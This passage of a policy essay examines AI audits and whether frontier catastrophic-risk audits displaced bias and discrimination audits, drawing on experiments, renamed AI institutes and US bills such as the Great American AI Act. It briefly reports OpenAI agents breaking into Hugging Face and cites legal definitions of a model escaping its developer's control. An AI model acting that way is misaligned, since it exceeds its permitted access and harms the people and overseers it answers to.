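A pooled fund is one way to arrange that. Each developer could contribute according to the computing power it uses, and the fund would pay auditors the same whatever they found. The randomised trial of environmental auditors that Raji and colleagues cited supports the idea. But a developer that disliked its report could leave a voluntary fund. And if developers still chose their own auditors, strict auditors would get less work even though the fund paid them.

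If the state assigned an auditor to each developer, a company could not replace a critical firm with a more cautious one, as X did under the Digital Services Act. Companies would apparently still pay their auditors under the California recommendations, which include a surcharge on audit fees. The surcharge would fund CalCompute, a public computing service, not the auditors. Having companies pay an assigned auditor could work if the state also set the fee. Otherwise a developer could limit an unwelcome audit by refusing to pay for enough hours.

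If the state assigned auditors to developers, officials might pick them for political reasons and could later pressure them by threatening their licences. Officials would also have few auditors to choose from. METR already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the state might often assign the same evaluators the companies would have picked. Developers also worry that an evaluator with several clients might carry secrets from one to another.

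Assigned auditors would also need a legal right to see the evidence. Without it, even an auditor with a secure income could report only on what the developer let it see. The European Commission can demand a model's weights and source code under the AI Act, whereas METR sees what Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to show it.

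## Whether frontier audits displaced attention to present-day harms

In 2025 and 2026, American politicians took up audits of frontier developers while federal agencies withdrew many of the rules behind hiring and lending audits. Some researchers had warned in 2023 that fear of future AI would crowd out concern for people whom software already treated unfairly. This warning combines four claims that each need their own evidence.

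| What may have moved | What displacement would look like |
|---|---|
| Money | A funder pays for tests of weapons risks out of a budget for tests of hiring bias |
| Staff | Auditors of credit models leave to study frontier models, and nobody replaces them |
| Political attention | A minister spends a summit on human extinction instead of unfair dismissals |
| Legal scope | A law or agency takes on catastrophic risk and stops covering discrimination |

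Displacement also requires a causal link. If a government cuts bias audits and funds frontier tests for unrelated reasons, the tests did not displace the audits.

### The 2023 dispute

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Three days later Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied in a statement published by DAIR (2023), Gebru's research institute. The four had written "Stochastic Parrots", the critique of language models at the centre of Google's dispute with Gebru and Mitchell. They objected that the letter focused on imagined "powerful digital minds" and addressed none of the current harms, such as the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power in a few companies.

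They wanted regulators to make developers disclose their training data and model architectures. Frontier auditors have since asked for much of the same information, and Anthropic withholds its architecture even from METR.

Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, made a similar argument in May, after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton warned about the technology. In June, the Nature editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* added that talk of an all-powerful machine would make countries race to build it, which would attract investment and weaken the case for regulation. Such talk would also let a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

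That October more than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and individuals signed an open letter calling the Bletchley summit a missed opportunity. They complained that the organisers had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI, and mentioned people fired by an algorithm or unfairly profiled for a loan.

Audits of frontier developers barely existed when these critics wrote about public debate and summit invitations, so their main claim was about political attention. Nature's prediction about regulation has held up poorly where frontier developers are concerned, because California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws about catastrophic risk. Its prediction about who would dominate has held up better, since Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the New York and Illinois laws before they passed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for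 the Infrastructure?* (2026).

### Replies to the critics

*Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) replies to the editorial. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) asks why people should not care about both kinds of risk, and appeals to the basic risk-management principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. A one-in-10,000 chance of killing ten million people equals 1,000 deaths on average.

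This is a good reason to start work early, but it does not settle how much work to do. If the chance were one in ten million, the average would be one death, and nobody can measure which figure is closer to the truth. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that after 60 years, the phenomena behind the predicted catastrophe, such as AI systems that strategically pursue the wrong goals, have not appeared. That argument has looked weaker since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, although nobody died in that attack.

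Another reply is that the two kinds of work help each other. Brauner and Chan (2023) argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that addressing current problems could help prevent extinction. Auditing offers some support for this. A legal right to inspect training data would help auditors look for both biased hiring records and hidden objectives. Joy Buolamwini, who co-wrote *Gender Shades*, also signed the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions for embedded evaluators. But even when the methods overlap, funding for one kind of audit may not support the other, and testing whether a model can hack a bank won't show whether it discriminates against women who apply for loans.

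The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* gives the third reply. People who start worrying about one danger from AI may become more alert to others, so public concern can grow. But parliaments and auditors have limited time, so work on one danger can still leave less time for others.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) tests the critics' reasoning step by step. Critics say, for instance, that talk of extinction increases investment in AI and so distracts from current harms. The paper offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT increased investment, which then made people more worried about extinction. It also questions whether more investment would necessarily distract from current harms.

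### Experiments and co-authorship

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) provides the best direct evidence on public concern. It reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Others read about current harms, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. The researchers then asked participants how much different risks worried them.

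In a study by Hoes and Gilardi at the University of Zurich, headlines about AI's threat to human survival made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about current harms. Participants were consistently more concerned about current harms than about extinction. According to the university, no earlier study had produced systematic data on the question.

These experiments bear on only one of the four claims, the one about political attention, and only indirectly. Voters who still worry about bias can press politicians to act on it, but reading a few headlines is different from years of news coverage, and the experiments did not measure what legislators, funders or regulators did. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the research, likewise concludes that the experiments count against a simple distraction effect in individuals but do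 not settle questions about funding, expertise and agenda-setting. It contrasts them with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

The closest evidence on staffing is Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller's study of co-authorship in 6,442 papers from 12 machine learning and language conferences between 2020 and 2025. More than 80% of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics, and about 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two fields.

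How striking the first figure is depends on the fields' relative sizes. If the fields were equally large and people chose co-authors at random, about 50% of collaborations would stay within a field. If one field had 80% of the researchers, 68% would. Either way, the fields are fairly separate, which weakens the reply that they already share institutions. This separation is also weak evidence against a large movement of staff, because people who change fields tend to bring some co-authors with them. The fields could still compete for the same graduates even if their researchers never wrote papers together.

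*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues against sharply separating catastrophic harms from other harms. If researchers define a field mainly by catastrophe, they may leave bias out of its scope without deciding to neglect it.

### New names for the government institutes

The clearest example of an organisation narrowing its remit is Britain's AI Safety Institute. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. An early study by the institute had tested for bias in career advice for teenagers.

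This supports the claim about scope, with two qualifications. The institute also gained a team on criminal misuse, including present-day harms such as fraud and child sexual abuse. And because it evaluates models rather than auditing companies, its change of remit did not end any legal duty to test for discrimination. Other parts of the government continued to support bias audits.

The British government's spending shows that it gave frontier AI priority, but not that it took money from work on present-day harms. In 2023 it gave the taskforce that became the institute an initial £100 million, about nine times the £11 million it later announced for new assurance methods. Both sums were new money, so showing displacement would require finding a budget for discrimination work that was cut to pay for frontier testing.

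The American institute changed for different reasons. In March 2025, *Wired* reported that new instructions to the institute's outside partners no longer mentioned AI safety, responsible AI or AI fairness. In June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The changes removed the word "safety" as well as fairness, so they are hard to describe as a victory for people worried about extinction.

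### What each law counts as harm

Obernolte and Trahan's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a draft bill in the US House of Representatives, shows how narrow frontier laws can be. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also result from the model giving help that is not publicly available with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. Illinois, which will require yearly audits of frontier developers from 2028, uses similar thresholds.

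| | Frontier audits in the draft bill | Federal hiring law | Federal lending law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Mass casualties or over $1 billion in property damage | Discrimination, including unjustified disparate impact | Intentional discrimination, and also disparate impact in home loans |
| Smallest case | More than 50 people, or the property threshold | One applicant | One borrower |
| Systems | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Any way of choosing workers | Any way of deciding on credit |

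Suppose a language model wrongly rejects 30,000 women for jobs and each loses $40,000 in pay. The total loss of $1.2 billion would not be a catastrophe under the draft bill, because lost wages are probably not property damage and rejecting job applicants is not one of the listed ways to cause a catastrophe. An auditor could correctly report that the developer had controlled its catastrophic risks even after this harm.

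Frontier laws and discrimination laws overlap very little. An AI agent that shut down a hospital's computers, for example, would not violate employment law. Passing a frontier law therefore doesn't by itself replace a discrimination law, but it can if legislators offer one in exchange for the other.

### The Great American AI Act

Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan proposed an exchange of this kind on June 4, 2026. Twice a year, auditors licensed by CAISI would check whether developers with over $500 million in annual revenue followed the Act and their own safety frameworks. The auditors would also judge whether each developer's precautions were adequate, which the draft defines as a model's expected benefits outweighing its catastrophic risk. If new information invalidated an earlier finding, the auditor would have seven days to tell CAISI. A developer that broke the audit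 rules could be fined up to $1 million a day for each violation.

A House draft bill would give CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). The draft would not take this money from civil rights agencies.

In exchange for the audits, the draft bill would ban state laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model" for three years. The audits would also lapse after three years unless Congress renewed them. The headline of Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) overstates the ban, because the draft spared general civil rights and consumer protection laws, as well as state rules about how people use AI. New York City's bias audits would probably have survived, since they concern tools that employers use.

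But the ban was much broader than the audits offered in return. Only models trained with more than 10^26 operations would count as frontier models, but the ban covered any model produced by machine learning, including a small one that ranks résumés. A state probably could not have required the vendor to test that model for adverse impact before selling it, and no federal auditor would have tested it instead.

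A state might have tried to reach the vendor indirectly by forbidding employers to use untested software. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, doubts that such workarounds would succeed. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because it effectively told slaughterhouses how to operate, which was a matter for federal law. Bullock expects courts to treat AI laws the same way. He thinks the draft would almost certainly override Colorado's replacement AI law and a Texas ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material. The Colorado prediction is debatable, because that law's duties to notify people and provide human review apply after a tool is in use.

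Bullock works on catastrophic risks and considers the draft's frontier rules the best proposed at the federal level. But he concluded that the bill would do more harm than good unless its sponsors narrowed the ban, and he says most of the AI safety community opposes it. Unions and consumer groups also rejected it. Two legislators were therefore willing to trade state protections for frontier audits, but the draft is not evidence that supporters of the audits wanted that trade.

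The sponsors soon split the draft into 11 bills, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), and on July 23 introduced the frontier rules as the FRONTIER Act. The act narrowed the ban on new state duties to catastrophic risks from frontier AI, according to a summary from Lori Trahan's office (2026), so states could still regulate employment and discrimination. On November 19 Trahan proposed letting stronger state frontier laws survive as well, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), but by November 29 she had not released the proposal's full text.

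*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bill's prospects are uncertain because Democrats won both chambers in November. Democrats may prefer to write a stronger bill in January.

### A separate political retreat

Efforts to override state AI laws did not begin with frontier audits. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium that, in Bullock's words, would have replaced those laws with "essentially nothing". The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law could override a state law like Colorado's, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Neither Trump's order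 nor the FTC's proposal offered frontier audits in exchange.

The retreat from disparate impact has even less to do with frontier AI. Trump's April 2025 order against disparate impact liability came more than a year before the Great American AI Act. The CFPB's new lending rule applies equally to human loan officers and machine learning models. These changes would very probably have happened even if nobody had proposed auditing OpenAI or Anthropic.

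The debate over catastrophic risk may still have taken time from people who could have defended the older rules. But more attention might not have saved those rules. The CFPB adopted its lending rule unchanged even though most of the public comments opposed it.
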